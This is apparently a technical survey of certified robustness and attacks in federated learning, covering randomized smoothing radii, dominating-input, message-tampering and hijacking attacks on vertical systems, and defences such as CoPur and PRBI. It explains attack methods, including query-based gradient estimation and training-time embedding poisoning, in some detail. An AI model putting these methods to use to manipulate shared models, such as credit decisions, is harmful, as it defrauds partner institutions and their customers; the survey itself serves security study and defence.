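In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used noise without adversarial training and studied when clients gain from training together. Most of their experiments rotated or shifted images. To certify against rotation, the device adds noise to the angle, classifies many rotated copies and applies the same formula, so the radius is a range of angles within which the answer cannot change. Such a guarantee can cover a clearly visible change, but only of the type chosen in advance.

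When CIFAR-10 was divided evenly among four clients, each had enough data to train an accurate and robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, federated training improved certified robustness by more than 20%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clients was much smaller than when each trained alone.

Personalisation, in which a client tunes the finished model locally, made almost no difference when the clients had already trained together for robustness, but helped a great deal when they had trained only for accuracy. In the latter case, a client could add robustness, for example against rotations, to the shared model in a short final phase. At low noise levels, this clearly beat training a robust model alone from the start and took far less computation. At higher noise levels, the two methods performed about equally well with 10 clients, but personalisation did better with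 100 clients, each of which had little data.

In a further experiment, each client trained its own model throughout, with a penalty for moving away from the average of all the models:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda L_i(\theta_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\|\theta_i - \bar\theta\|_2^2\Big]$$

A small $\lambda$ keeps the models close together. Almost every value of $\lambda$ that Alfarra and colleagues tried gave better certified robustness than standard federated training. The smallest, 0.1, worked best against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, but the best value varied in other tests.

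This is the opposite of pFedDef, where being different from the attacker's model is useful in itself. A smoothed model gains nothing from being different, because its certificate already assumes an attacker who knows everything, and it loses accuracy under noise if it has learned from too little data. However, all these experiments used evenly divided data, and clients whose data differ might benefit from more personal models.

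### Certified radii and the budgets attackers use

Radii and attack budgets can be compared only if they use the same pixel scale. Cohen and colleagues equate a radius of 0.5 with 127/255, so their pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the common attack budget of 8/255 per value allows a change of length up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. With noise of 0.25, the certified radius is only 0.95 even if the network gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies. With noise of 0.5, the maximum rises to 1.9, but a radius of 1.74 requires the same answer on at least 99.97% of noisy copies. A more attainable radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against changes of only about 2.3/255 per value when all the values change.

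Kim and colleagues' internal attackers had a budget of 4.5, which is far larger than these radii if pixel values in their experiments also ran from 0 to 1. Many image programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about a quarter for CIFAR-10. If the experiments did this, 4.5 would correspond to about 1.1, which the certificate covers for some images at the higher noise level. Either way, a smoothed model may withstand larger alterations than its certificate covers, but only testing with attacks could show whether it does.

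### Vertical systems

In a vertical system, the parties would have to smooth their features jointly. Each would add noise to its own share, run its bottom model on every noisy copy and send the resulting embeddings, so each party could have to send a thousand embeddings for one query. The procedure also relies on the telecom operator to add the noise honestly.

The bank could avoid both problems by adding noise to the embeddings it receives and running only the top model many times. *REaaS* (2023) uses a related arrangement for a customer who builds a classifier on features computed by an outside service. The radius then applies to changes in the embedding, so the main difficulty is that a dishonest operator has no reason to stay within that radius.

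In 2024, Qiu, Pu and colleagues proposed in *Integer Is Enough* that parties round their embeddings to whole numbers, partly to make the system less sensitive to small changes. On CIFAR-10 with 16-number embeddings, rounding left accuracy at about 75%. They used smoothing to estimate a radius for the rounded system as a way of comparing designs. Rounding doesn't limit a malicious party, since it can choose whole numbers far from the honest ones.

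Guarantees for models that combine several kinds of input come closer to what a vertical system needs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a classifier that uses text and images together, with a separate budget for each, and tests the certificate with an attack that alters the text and the image in turn. *MMCert* (2024) randomly selects elements of each input, such as video frames and audio samples, instead of adding noise. Separate budgets would suit a bank and an operator, but both methods assume that the attacker leaves most of each input intact or changes it only slightly, which is false if the operator replaces its whole contribution. Later sections explain CoPur's recovery guarantee and the margin guarantee for combined predictions, which are better suited to dishonest participants because they do not require false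 messages to be close to the true ones.

### Large changes, unfamiliar inputs and other guarantees

A certified radius covers only small additive changes. On an ImageNet photograph, an alteration of length 1.0 could change one colour value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A sticker that turns 10 × 10 pixels from black to white changes 300 colour values by 1 each, which gives a length of √300, or about 17, far larger than any radius in the table above. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns in its title against treating certification as proof that a deployed model is secure.

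The certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. If a model trained on cats and dogs classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a fox as "dog", the wrong answer gets a large radius. An input that an attacker has already pushed far past the boundary can have a large radius for the same reason.

Two similar-sounding guarantees in federated learning address different problems. *CRFL* (2021) adds noise to the model's parameters instead of the input, and guarantees that a limited backdoor planted during training does not change a prediction. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) bounds a model's overall performance on new clients from the original network and on a different network of clients. A hospital could use such a bound to judge whether a shared model is likely to work for its patients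 in general, but not whether the model's answer for a particular unusual patient is reliable.

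## Attacks through one party's share of the features

In a vertical system, a dishonest party can replace its whole contribution to a prediction, so a guarantee against small changes gives little protection. Suppose a bank and a fintech (financial technology) firm jointly decide whether a customer gets credit. The bank knows the customer's income and past loans, and the fintech knows their online payments. For each application, the fintech can change its features or the embedding it computes from them. It cannot see the bank's features, the bank's bottom model or the top model, but in many designs it receives the final answer. It therefore needs a contribution that produces the answer it wants whatever the bank contributes.

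### Inputs that override the other party

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call such a contribution an adversarial dominating input. Let $f$ be the score that the joint model gives to the attacker's chosen class, and let $D_B$ be the distribution of the bank's ordinary inputs. The fintech's input $x_A^*$ is dominating if

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x_B \sim D_B}\big[f(x_A^*, x_B)\big] \le \epsilon$$

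for some small $\epsilon$, which means that the score hardly moves when the bank's input changes.

Suppose the score for "approve" is the logistic function of $a + b$, or $1/(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, where $a$ comes from the fintech and $b$, which lies between −2 and 2, comes from the bank. If the fintech sends $a = 0$, the score can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so the bank's data determine the outcome. If it sends $a = 6$, the score stays between 0.982 and 0.9997. The score's variance is at most a quarter of its squared range, so it cannot exceed about 0.145 when $a = 0$ or 0.00008 when $a = 6$.

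The variance of the score does not reliably show whether an input controls the decision. With $a = 2.5$ the score ranges from 0.62 to 0.99, so a system that approves above 0.5 approves everyone, even though the variance may be as high as 0.03. Scores between 0.49 and 0.51 have a tiny variance, but the decision still depends on the bank. In their experiments, Pang and colleagues therefore count decisions, and call an input dominating if it forces the chosen class for at least 95% of the other party's test inputs, or 99% under a stricter threshold.

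An ordinary adversarial example is made for one complete input. For an applicant with $b = -0.5$, the fintech could get an approval with $a = 0.6$, but the same value would fail for an applicant with $b = -2$. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single alteration that misleads a model when added to many inputs, but it usually changes all the features. On MNIST, with each party holding half of every image, universal perturbations fooled the joint model about 90% of the time. When one party applied them to its own half, none of its inputs reached the 95% threshold, compared with about 34% for dominating inputs. The comparison favours dominating inputs because the perturbations had presumably been computed for whole images, and it does not show how well a universal perturbation designed for one half would work.

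### Why dominating inputs exist

Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist in two common kinds of vertical system. In logistic regression, each party multiplies its features by its weights, and the system applies the logistic function to the sum. Pang and colleagues model the bank's data as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, derive an approximate formula for the variance of the score, and show that it tends to zero as the fintech's contribution goes to minus infinity. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so large positive contributions work equally well. The proof requires only that the fintech's features have some nonzero weight and can take any value.

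The second proof covers a neural network whose top model is a single layer followed by a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. A large negative contribution from the fintech makes the output zero for every customer. This satisfies the definition, but it fixes the chosen class's score at its lowest value, the opposite of what the attacker wants. A large positive contribution could make the model choose that class, but the bank's share would still change the score as much as before, so the variance condition would not hold.

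Another proof is meant to cover attackers who must keep their features within a realistic range, but the proof's condition for logistic regression has the wrong sign. With a single Gaussian and $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the printed condition holds in a case where the bound on the variance is 0.25. The evidence for realistic inputs is therefore experimental.

### Estimating gradients from answers

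The fintech cannot calculate a gradient through models it does not have, but it can estimate one by changing its contribution slightly and watching the answer. Let $v$ be the contribution, $L$ a loss that is low when the system gives the desired answer, $h$ a small number, and $e_i$ a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} \approx \frac{L(v + h e_i) - L(v - h e_i)}{2h}$$

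If $h$ is 0.01 and the loss is 0.62 after the increase and 0.60 after the decrease, the slope is about 1, so lowering $v_i$ should reduce the loss. Estimating the full gradient takes two queries for each number in the contribution. An embedding of 16 numbers needs 32 queries per gradient, and one of 10,752 numbers, the size used in one of Pang and colleagues' systems, needs 21,504.

A less demanding method is the random-direction estimate that Chen and colleagues used in training for randomised smoothing. It changes all the numbers at once in several random directions and averages the directions, giving more weight to those that raise the loss. It can use far fewer directions than there are numbers, but this makes the estimate noisier.

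Pang and colleagues use estimated gradients to lower both the loss for the chosen class and the sensitivity of the output to the other party's features. They work through about 20 of the other party's records one at a time and add each resulting change to the fintech's input. To get answers for those records, the fintech conspires with a few bank customers, who tell it what the bank knows about them. Estimating the gradients also requires slightly altered versions of the same records, so the customers have to change their data or open second accounts. The system has to score the same customers repeatedly because the fintech's input changes at each step.

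A few records are enough because the changes that work for different records point in similar directions. On MNIST, inputs rebuilt from five main directions dominated more than 80% of the other party's data, and on CIFAR-10 they dominated nearly all of it. In a linear model, the best direction is the same for every record.

### Success rates by system

The table gives the percentage of the attacker's test inputs that dominated the other party at the 95% threshold, before and after the attack. The Credit data describe credit card customers, Vehicle contains measurements of vehicle silhouettes, and NUS-WIDE combines web images with text. In the last system, one party holds photographs and the other asks questions about them. An image counts as dominating in that system only if it determines the answers to all the questions about it, usually 3 to 10.

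| System | Data | Unaltered | Unlimited change | Bounded change | Bounded, knowing only the range of the other party's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Credit | 25.0 | 99.0 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Logistic regression | Vehicle | 0.9 | 96.4 | 87.1 | 57.2 |
| Neural network | NUS-WIDE | 0.0 | 45.2 | 40.0 | 14.9 |
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.9 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 15.5 |
| Neural network | CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 69.3 |
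| Questions about images | VQA v2.0 | 0.8 | 41.5 | 10.9 | 21.4 |

A low success rate is less reassuring here than in most evasion experiments, where a rate of 34% means that about two thirds of attacks fail. In this case, a third of the starting inputs led to a contribution that the attacker can use with nearly every customer, and the attacker needs only one that gives the desired answer.

The Credit results overstate what the attack adds. An unaltered input already determined the model's answer for 82% of the other party's data on average. In a separate comparison, 53% of randomly chosen inputs passed the 95% threshold on Credit, while none did on MNIST, NUS-WIDE or CIFAR-10.

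"Bounded" changes can also be fairly large. The limit for each feature is its variance, which is in squared units, so the limit makes sense only after rescaling. For example, an income with a standard deviation of 20,000 has a variance of 400 million. If every feature is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can move each by a full standard deviation.

In the last column, the attacker replaces the customers' records with 20 random ones drawn from the range of the other party's features. The attacker then doesn't need to know what typical records look like, but the other party still has to process the random records to produce answers. White-box access to the other party's model helped mainly on Credit, where it raised the bounded success rate from 54% to 88%. On MNIST it raised the rate by less than one point.

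How the features are divided matters more. Fewer than 1% of unaltered inputs dominated when MNIST images were split evenly, but 72% did when one party held 19 of the 28 columns. Attacks succeed less often when the features are divided among more parties. With five parties instead of two, the white-box success rate for bounded changes fell from 34.5% to 3.2% on MNIST and from 98.9% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues recommend that parties contribute comparable amounts of information, but parties such as a bank and a fintech have little control over how informative their records are.

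### Searching for weaknesses with the other party's help

A testing tool found the 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours, so the figure does not measure what an attacker could do alone. Fuzz testing feeds a program many automatically varied inputs to find faults. In Pang and colleagues' version, the honest party cooperates by reporting how sensitive each joint answer was to its own features. The tool keeps the variations that lower this sensitivity and varies them further. The honest party shares only one number per test, which reveals less than its records would but could still leak some information.

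The total adds 1,689 inputs found at the 95% threshold to 631 found at the 99% threshold. It may count some inputs twice, because any input that passes the 99% threshold also passes the 95% one. The running times listed for the six datasets add up to only 52 hours, or to 92 if the tool ran separately for each threshold.

### Payment for contributions

In some vertical systems, the parties are paid for each prediction according to how much their data contributed to it. A fintech that makes the bank's data irrelevant could claim most of the payment as well as control the decision. Pang and colleagues estimated this effect because the software they tested did not calculate payments. When the attacker switched from honest to dominating inputs, its share rose from 49% to 86% on NUS-WIDE, from 46% to 86% on Credit, and from 43% to 75% on CIFAR-10.

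These shares depend on how contributions are measured. Pang and colleagues describe summing the absolute gradients of the output with respect to each party's features. In logistic regression, the ratio between the two parties' gradients depends only on their weights, so a false input could not change the shares. The Credit system uses logistic regression, so these gradients alone cannot explain the rise in share from 46% to 86%.

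Another method replaces one party's data with another customer's and checks whether the answer changes. In the worked example with $a = 6$, replacing the bank's data would not change the answer, so the bank would earn nothing. Pang and colleagues also used a method of this kind for questions about images, and the attacker's share rose from 51% to 100% of the payment, compared with a rise from only 28% to 35% under the gradient method.

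### Defences against dominating inputs

Adversarial training gave little protection. With the white-box attack and bounded changes, the success rate fell only from 34.5% to 33.4% on MNIST, and it rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on Credit. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand small changes to particular inputs, but it does not stop the model from relying on one party when that party's evidence is strong.

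A detector that clustered the attacker's embeddings was 60% to 85% accurate at the 95% threshold, on test sets where half the inputs were dominating inputs. It needed labelled examples, which a bank would have to create by attacking its own system. Detecting the attack from the raw features was harder, and a classifier trained to do so scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

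Pang and colleagues had more success when they continued training the model on dominating inputs they had already found. Only 36% of these inputs on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10 still dominated afterwards, and clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But they tested only old inputs, and an attacker would search for new ones against the updated model. The extra training also gives more influence to the other party, which might also turn dishonest.

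### Altering messages between the parties and the server

*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an outside attacker who intercepts messages between the clients and a server that runs the top model. The attacker doesn't know the models or the original features, but can alter and resend embeddings and read the class probabilities that the server returns. It can interfere with only a few clients at a time, and can change each embedding value by at most a fraction $\beta$ of the range of the intercepted values. For example, if the intercepted values range from 0 to 5 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the attacker can change each by at most 1.5.

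The attack has an inner and an outer search. The inner search computes a perturbation for each input with the random-direction estimate described above. In the experiments, the server accepted up to 2,000 queries about the same input, on the assumption that a real system would allow repeats because messages sometimes get lost. An attacker that uses 100 directions for each estimate can therefore update the perturbation about 20 times.

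The outer search finds which clients to attack. An attacker who can alter the messages of 2 out of 7 clients has $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ possible sets to choose from, and one who can alter the messages of 3 out of 28 has 3,276. Yao and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each set of clients is a machine, and its payout is the attack success rate on a batch of inputs.

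A standard solution, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible average payouts for each machine, draws one value at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. Machines with little data have wide ranges, so the method still tries them. Yao and colleagues narrow the search by having the attacker also track the highest success rate seen so far for each set of clients. If one pair averages 60% and another has never exceeded 40%, the attacker leaves the second pair out of the draw. In the first rounds, the attacker tries all sets without this rule, since a few unlucky results might otherwise eliminate a good set.

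Regret is the total success that the attacker loses by not choosing the best set from the start. According to the theorem, each set that remains a serious candidate adds regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and each other set adds at most a constant. Under plain Thompson sampling, every inferior set could add logarithmic regret.

The constants may be enormous, however. The bound on how often the attacker tries an inferior set includes the term $4N/\Delta^2$, where $N$ is the number of sets and $\Delta$ is the difference between the best success rate and that set's. With 3,276 sets and a difference of ten percentage points, this term is 1.3 million rounds for a single set. The proof also has a gap, because it relies on an inequality that requires a certain probability bound to be below one, and the bound as printed is always above two. The experiments are better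 evidence that the search works.

In those experiments, Yao and colleagues used six datasets of tables, images and text, divided among 6 to 10 clients. The success rate was 38% to 99% for targeted attacks and 41% to 99% for untargeted ones. The attack did much better with the best set of clients than with the others. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 21 possible pairs, the attacker settled on the best pair after about 140 rounds, while plain Thompson sampling was still trying different pairs. Raising $\beta$ above 0.3 brought almost no further improvement. Attacking a deeper top model sometimes took fewer queries than attacking a shallower one, so making the model larger is not in itself a defence.

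Yao and colleagues tested three defences on Fashion-MNIST:

- Randomised smoothing added noise to the embeddings and took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies.
- Dropout randomly switched off part of the top model during training, so that it would rely less on any single value.
- Manifold projection passed the embeddings through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean embeddings, before the top model used them.

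All three defenses reduced the success of targeted attacks at $\beta = 0.3$. Against untargeted attacks at $\beta = 0.1$, smoothing and dropout helped only marginally, while manifold projection lowered the success rate by 35% to 72%. The attacker had no special knowledge of the autoencoder, but it estimated gradients from the defended system's outputs, so the estimates reflected the autoencoder's effect. This makes the result stronger than a test with inputs made for an undefended model. CoPur, covered in the next section, also repairs embeddings before the top model uses them.

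### Hijacking the joint model as one party

A party to the system can attack without intercepting anything, because the server already accepts its embeddings. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a financial company that supplies features for a bank's loan decisions and secretly offers applicants a better result. Each person may be allowed only one application within a certain period, so the company prepares a false embedding in advance instead of searching for one during the application.

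In their replay attack, the company records embeddings from past cases that the system placed in the desired class with high confidence, and later sends one in place of an applicant's real embedding. A recorded embedding comes from a real customer, so it may pass a check for false embeddings. In their generation attack, the company starts from an embedding of zeros and improves it with the one-number-at-a-time estimates described above. It practises on cases that the system confidently puts in one class, such as "refuse", until the embedding moves them to another. The false embedding only has to work for applicants from the first class, so it is easier to find than one that works for everybody. There are 90 possible pairs of starting and target class when the system has ten classes, and two for a loan decision.

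The experiments used two parties and varied the attacker's share of the features from 10% to 90%. The search ran for at most 300 iterations, which allows fewer than 20 adjustments on average to each of the embedding's 16 numbers. On company bankruptcy records, advertising clicks and film reviews, the generation attack succeeded almost 99% of the time once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed over half of each image to succeed often. On photographs of facial expressions, the success rate reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the features.

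Qiu and colleagues suggest that tables and text are easier to attack because a party receives complete attributes or words, whereas half of an image may not contain a complete object. They also tested a simpler attack that multiplies a real embedding from the desired class by a number such as 10. When the attacker held more than half of the features, this attack also worked, and it beat replay on tasks with many classes. As in the logistic example, a party with enough weight may only need to scale up its contribution.

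### Preparing the model during training

A party with few features may be unable to change the decision with any embedding, because the top model gives its embedding little weight. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a poisoning phase. During joint training, the attacker adds the same random pattern to its embeddings for a few examples it knows belong to the desired class. The top model learns to associate the pattern with that class and becomes more sensitive to the attacker's contribution. At prediction time, the attacker starts its search for a false embedding from this pattern instead of from zeros.

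The attacker altered 1% of the desired class's training examples, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. When the attacker held half of each image, the success rate of the generation attack rose from nearly 60% to over 90%, and that of the replay attack rose from 30% to 47%. On a two-class task, an attacker with only 10% of the features succeeded almost 90% of the time. Unlike an ordinary backdoor trigger, the pattern alone usually did not change the answer, although it did on the advertising and film review data when the attacker held more than half of the features.

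Qiu and colleagues compare the problem to the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants lie. With two parties there is no majority, so a neutral server cannot tell which embedding is false. A bank that runs the top model itself can at least trust its own features. It could give more weight to its own data when the two embeddings disagree, but it would then gain less from working with another company. Qiu and colleagues also tested dropout and input transformations as defences, and report that both gave limited protection and made the system less accurate when there was no attack.

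If the attacker never sees the system's probabilities, it can train a surrogate model on its own embeddings and a small set of known labels, then use the surrogate to search for a false embedding. Because the surrogate is trained without the bank's features, the attacker makes the embedding's signal for the desired class as strong as it can, hoping to outweigh those features.

### How realistic the attacks are

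The requirements of the attacks differ more than their success rates suggest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What it must know or receive | Queries | How often it can reuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating input, Pang and colleagues | Its own features | Joint answers for about 20 records planted with the other party | Repeated queries about those records | With nearly every customer |
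| Altered messages, Yao and colleagues | Embeddings from a few clients in transit | Class probabilities | Up to 2,000 per input | Not at all, since each input needs a new perturbation |
| Replay, Qiu and colleagues | Its own embedding | Which past cases got the desired answer with high confidence | None beyond normal use | With many customers |
| Generation, Qiu and colleagues | Its own embedding | Class probabilities | A few hundred | With customers from one class |
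| Generation after poisoning, Qiu and colleagues | Its own embedding, also during training | Class probabilities and a few training labels | A few hundred | With customers from one class |

Altering messages is the least realistic of these attacks for an outsider, because message authentication would expose the changes. The attacker would have to break into the clients' own systems, and the bandit search assumes that the attacker can switch to a different set of clients in every round. The attack could also take nearly 36 million queries over 140 rounds in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, where each round had 128 inputs with up to 2,000 queries each. A limit on repeated queries, a defence covered later, would hamper this attack far more than the others.

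Dominating inputs need fewer queries but more preparation. A fintech would have to recruit bank customers, and the bank would have to keep scoring the same few people while the fintech's data about them kept changing. It is hard to imagine a legitimate reason for this. Once the search is over, though, the fintech could use the inputs it found for months without making any unusual queries.

Both attacks, like the generation attack, also depend on feedback. If a bank that runs the top model kept the probabilities to itself, a data party would have to rely on a surrogate. Qiu and colleagues argue that a data party may have a legitimate claim to the probabilities, for its own decisions or to check that its payment is fair. A bank could give an attacker less information by returning only the decision or by calculating payments in monthly totals.

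The replay attack is the most plausible for a company that already supplies features. It needs no optimisation, and the false embedding comes from a real person. Even without probabilities, the company could learn from a few customers that the bank approved their loans, and record their embeddings. It could not tell which approvals were the most confident. The attack would succeed less often than one using a generated embedding, and in the experiments it generally needed over half of the features, which a supplier of supplementary data may not have. To prevent the attack, the bank would have to verify that each embedding was computed from the right applicant's data. VeFIA's audits, described in the next section, address a related problem.

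## Repairing and auditing what the parties send

A bank that suspects an embedding is false can compare it with what other parties sent about the same person, or check how the sender computed it. Comparison may be enough to repair the embedding, but it works only to the extent that the parties' data overlap. Checking the computation requires secure hardware on the sender's machine.

### Repairing a false embedding

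*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) proposed repairing embeddings before the top model uses them. The method assumes that facts about the same person or situation tend to agree, so the combined vector of honest parties' embeddings should lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the vector has entries. It also assumes that an attacker who controls a few parties can change only those parties' blocks of the combined vector, though by any amount.

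Let $h$ be the combined vector that the server receives, and $h_i$ the block from party $i$. The server first learns the surface by training an autoencoder on clean embeddings. The encoder $E$ compresses a vector, the decoder $D$ rebuilds it, and a vector $l$ lies on the surface if $D(E(l)) = l$. Ideally, the server would find the vector on the surface that differs from $h$ in the fewest blocks, but that search takes far too long. CoPur instead minimises the total length of the differences:

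$$\min_{l}\; \sum_{i} \|h_i - l_i\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l$$

If a party sends nothing, the sum leaves out its block and the surface supplies the missing values.

Adding up lengths rather than squared lengths makes a large difference. Suppose five parties each send a single number, and honest parties always send the same one. The surface is then the set of vectors with five equal entries. If four parties send 2 and a liar sends 50, CoPur minimises the sum of the absolute differences and gives 2, the median. Ordinary projection onto the surface minimises the sum of the squared differences and gives 11.6, the mean. If the liar sends 500, projection gives 101.6, while CoPur still gives 2.

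Liu and colleagues prove when the repair is exact. Let $v$ be the difference between any two vectors on the surface, and $B$ any set of $q$ blocks that the attacker might corrupt. The server recovers the honest vector if, for every such $v$ and $B$,

$$\sum_{i \notin B} \|v_i\|_2 \;>\; \sum_{i \in B} \|v_i\|_2$$

In other words, more than half of the difference between any two people must appear in the honest parties' blocks. This is enough to recover the honest vector $l$. Compared with the total for $l$, the total for a wrong candidate $l + v$ is higher by $\|v_i\|$ for each honest block and lower by at most $\|v_i\|$ for each corrupted block. The increases outweigh the reductions, so $l$ has the lower total however large the corruption is. In the example with five numbers, the condition holds for two liars but not for three. Even when the parties' data overlap perfectly, the liars must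 be a minority.

A real autoencoder rebuilds honest vectors only approximately. If its total error is at most $\delta$, a second theorem requires the honest side of the inequality to be larger by more than $2\delta$ for every $v$ longer than some $\Delta$. The repaired vector is then within $\Delta$ of the honest one, after both have passed through the autoencoder. Randomised smoothing then becomes useful again, because a top model with a certified radius of $\Delta$ around the repaired vector gives the same answer as it would have without the attack. The radius only has to cover the error left after the repair, not the attacker's whole alteration.

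Liu and colleagues tested CoPur on two datasets. ExtraSensory contains readings from a user's phone and watch, and the model predicts whether the user is sitting. Each of ten parties holds one kind of reading, such as location, sound or time of day. In NUS-WIDE, two parties hold image features and two hold text features. The table gives accuracy in per cent when one party sends an embedding designed to make the model give a chosen answer, with no limit on the embedding's size.

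| Defence | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Randomised smoothing of the embeddings | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| Majority vote over random subsets of parties | 65.3 | 59.6 |
| Projection onto the surface | 81.3 | 53.6 |
| CoPur | 83.7 | 79.0 |

On NUS-WIDE, plain projection came within 2.4 points of CoPur, so the autoencoder alone accounts for most of the gain. On ExtraSensory, CoPur was 25 points better, and its results varied by about 5 points, against 36 for projection. The attacking party in the ExtraSensory test held only the time of day, which shows that a minor source may have a large influence on a model when the source's embedding can take any value.

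In another test on ExtraSensory, some parties reversed the signs of their embeddings and made them ten times larger. CoPur remained highly accurate with three such parties out of ten, but its accuracy fell noticeably with four, the most that the theorem could ever allow. The number of dishonest parties a given system tolerates depends on its data. Liu and colleagues leave a method for calculating this number to future work, so a group that installed CoPur would not know how many dishonest parties the theorem allows in its own system.

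### Lies that agree with the other parties

Two loan applicants may look identical in the bank's records even though only the first pays her telephone bills. If the operator sends the first applicant's embedding in place of the second's, the combined vector still lies on the surface, so CoPur leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the server cannot recover the true embedding when two cases differ only in the block that the attacker controls.

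This is also when the operator's data are most valuable, since they tell the bank something it could not otherwise know. When a party adds more to what the others know, the others are less able to repair its lies. CoPur therefore suits ten sensors on one person better than a bank and an operator. With only two parties, the general theorem gives no guarantee if either one lies. A bank that trusts its own block could apply the condition to the operator's block alone, but any two applicants would then have to differ more in the bank's data than in the operator's, which would leave the bank little reason to pay for the operator's data.

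CoPur limits which false embeddings an attacker can use successfully. If an operator replayed a rich customer's embedding for an applicant with no income, it would conflict with the other parties' embeddings, and the repair might remove the conflict. To get past the repair, the operator would have to choose an embedding that fits what the other parties are likely to send. Such an embedding can still change the model's decision for borderline applicants.

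None of the attacks in the main experiments searched for such embeddings. One was designed to mislead the top model, and another reversed signs. An attacker who can query the whole system could also estimate gradients through the repair. Yao and colleagues' attackers did this with manifold projection, which stopped only some of their attacks. CoPur's block structure may make the search harder, but its measured accuracy does not show how well it would withstand such an attack. Purification is a weak defence if nothing else limits the attacker's queries.

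CoPur also assumes that nobody tampers with training. Liu and colleagues are considering sensors with a single owner, who can protect them during training. They point out that a malicious party in a vertical federated system would probably attack during training too. Such a party could send false embeddings while the server trains the autoencoder, which would then treat them as normal.

### Vehicles that check one another

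Researchers have studied mutual checks most actively in vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Each vehicle turns its laser scans into a feature map and sends it to nearby vehicles. Each vehicle then fuses the maps it receives with its own and looks for objects in the result, including ones it cannot see itself. A malicious vehicle can send a false map that causes others to miss a real car or detect one that isn't there.

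ROBOSAC, a defence from 2023, looks for a group of honest vehicles by trial and error. According to *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the receiving vehicle draws a random subset of the others, fuses their maps with its own, and compares the objects it finds with those it detects alone. If the results disagree too much, it draws again. With two attackers among four other vehicles, only one of the six possible pairs is honest, so finding it takes six random draws on average. In tests with five vehicles in *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ROBOSAC needed an average of 7.1 checks per frame and at most 46.

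The comparison also has to tolerate some disagreement, because vehicles share data to reveal objects that the receiving vehicle cannot see. An attacker can hide false objects within that tolerance. And the receiving vehicle's own view may be false, for example if someone shines a laser into its scanner.

Yu and colleagues' defence, PRBI, therefore does not assume that any vehicle is honest and uses the previous frame as its reference. It matches the objects in the two frames, then divides the number of matches by the number of distinct objects across the two frames to get a similarity score. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the score is 9/11, or 0.82. Without an attack, consecutive frames scored about 0.8, while attacked frames rarely scored above 0.3.

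In each frame, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's maps separately, and checks both results against the reference. Every vehicle in a group receives that group's pass or fail. An attacker should never pass, so a vehicle that keeps failing becomes suspect. PRBI estimates the number of attackers from the share $\eta$ of all recorded results that are passes:

$$m = \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta}$$

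It then rounds $m$ down and puts that many of the most suspect vehicles into one group and the rest into a second. If $m$ is too low, an attacker remains in the second group, that group fails, and $m$ tends to rise. Once all the attackers are in the first group, the second group passes and $m$ falls again. As a result, $m$ settles near the true number of attackers.

With five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker, usually within two to five frames, and needed 2.5 checks per frame on average. When two of the five were malicious, it misjudged 6% of the honest vehicles. Unlike CoPur, it worked even when four of the five were malicious, because it uses earlier frames as its reference instead of relying on a majority of the vehicles.

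Larger groups take much longer. For the estimate to reach ten attackers, the share of passes must fall to $2^{-10}$, or one in 1,024. Twenty vehicles record 20 results per frame, so even a single pass takes about 51 frames to become that rare. Yu and colleagues measured about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds at ten frames a second) with 20. Some of the vehicles may be out of range by then. In the meantime, the receiving vehicle works only with vehicles that have passed at least once, so the delay mostly means that it goes without help from honest vehicles it has not yet cleared.

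PRBI makes sharing worthwhile again but does not undo all the damage. With one common fusion method, two attackers lowered average precision (a 0-to-100 score for finding objects) from 80.7 to 17.0. PRBI raised it to 68.9, above the 56.4 that a vehicle scored on its own. On average across two strictness levels for matching objects, PRBI recovered 79.4% to 86.9% of the lost precision, depending on the attack. The abstract describes these figures as shares of the precision before the attack, which the results do not support.

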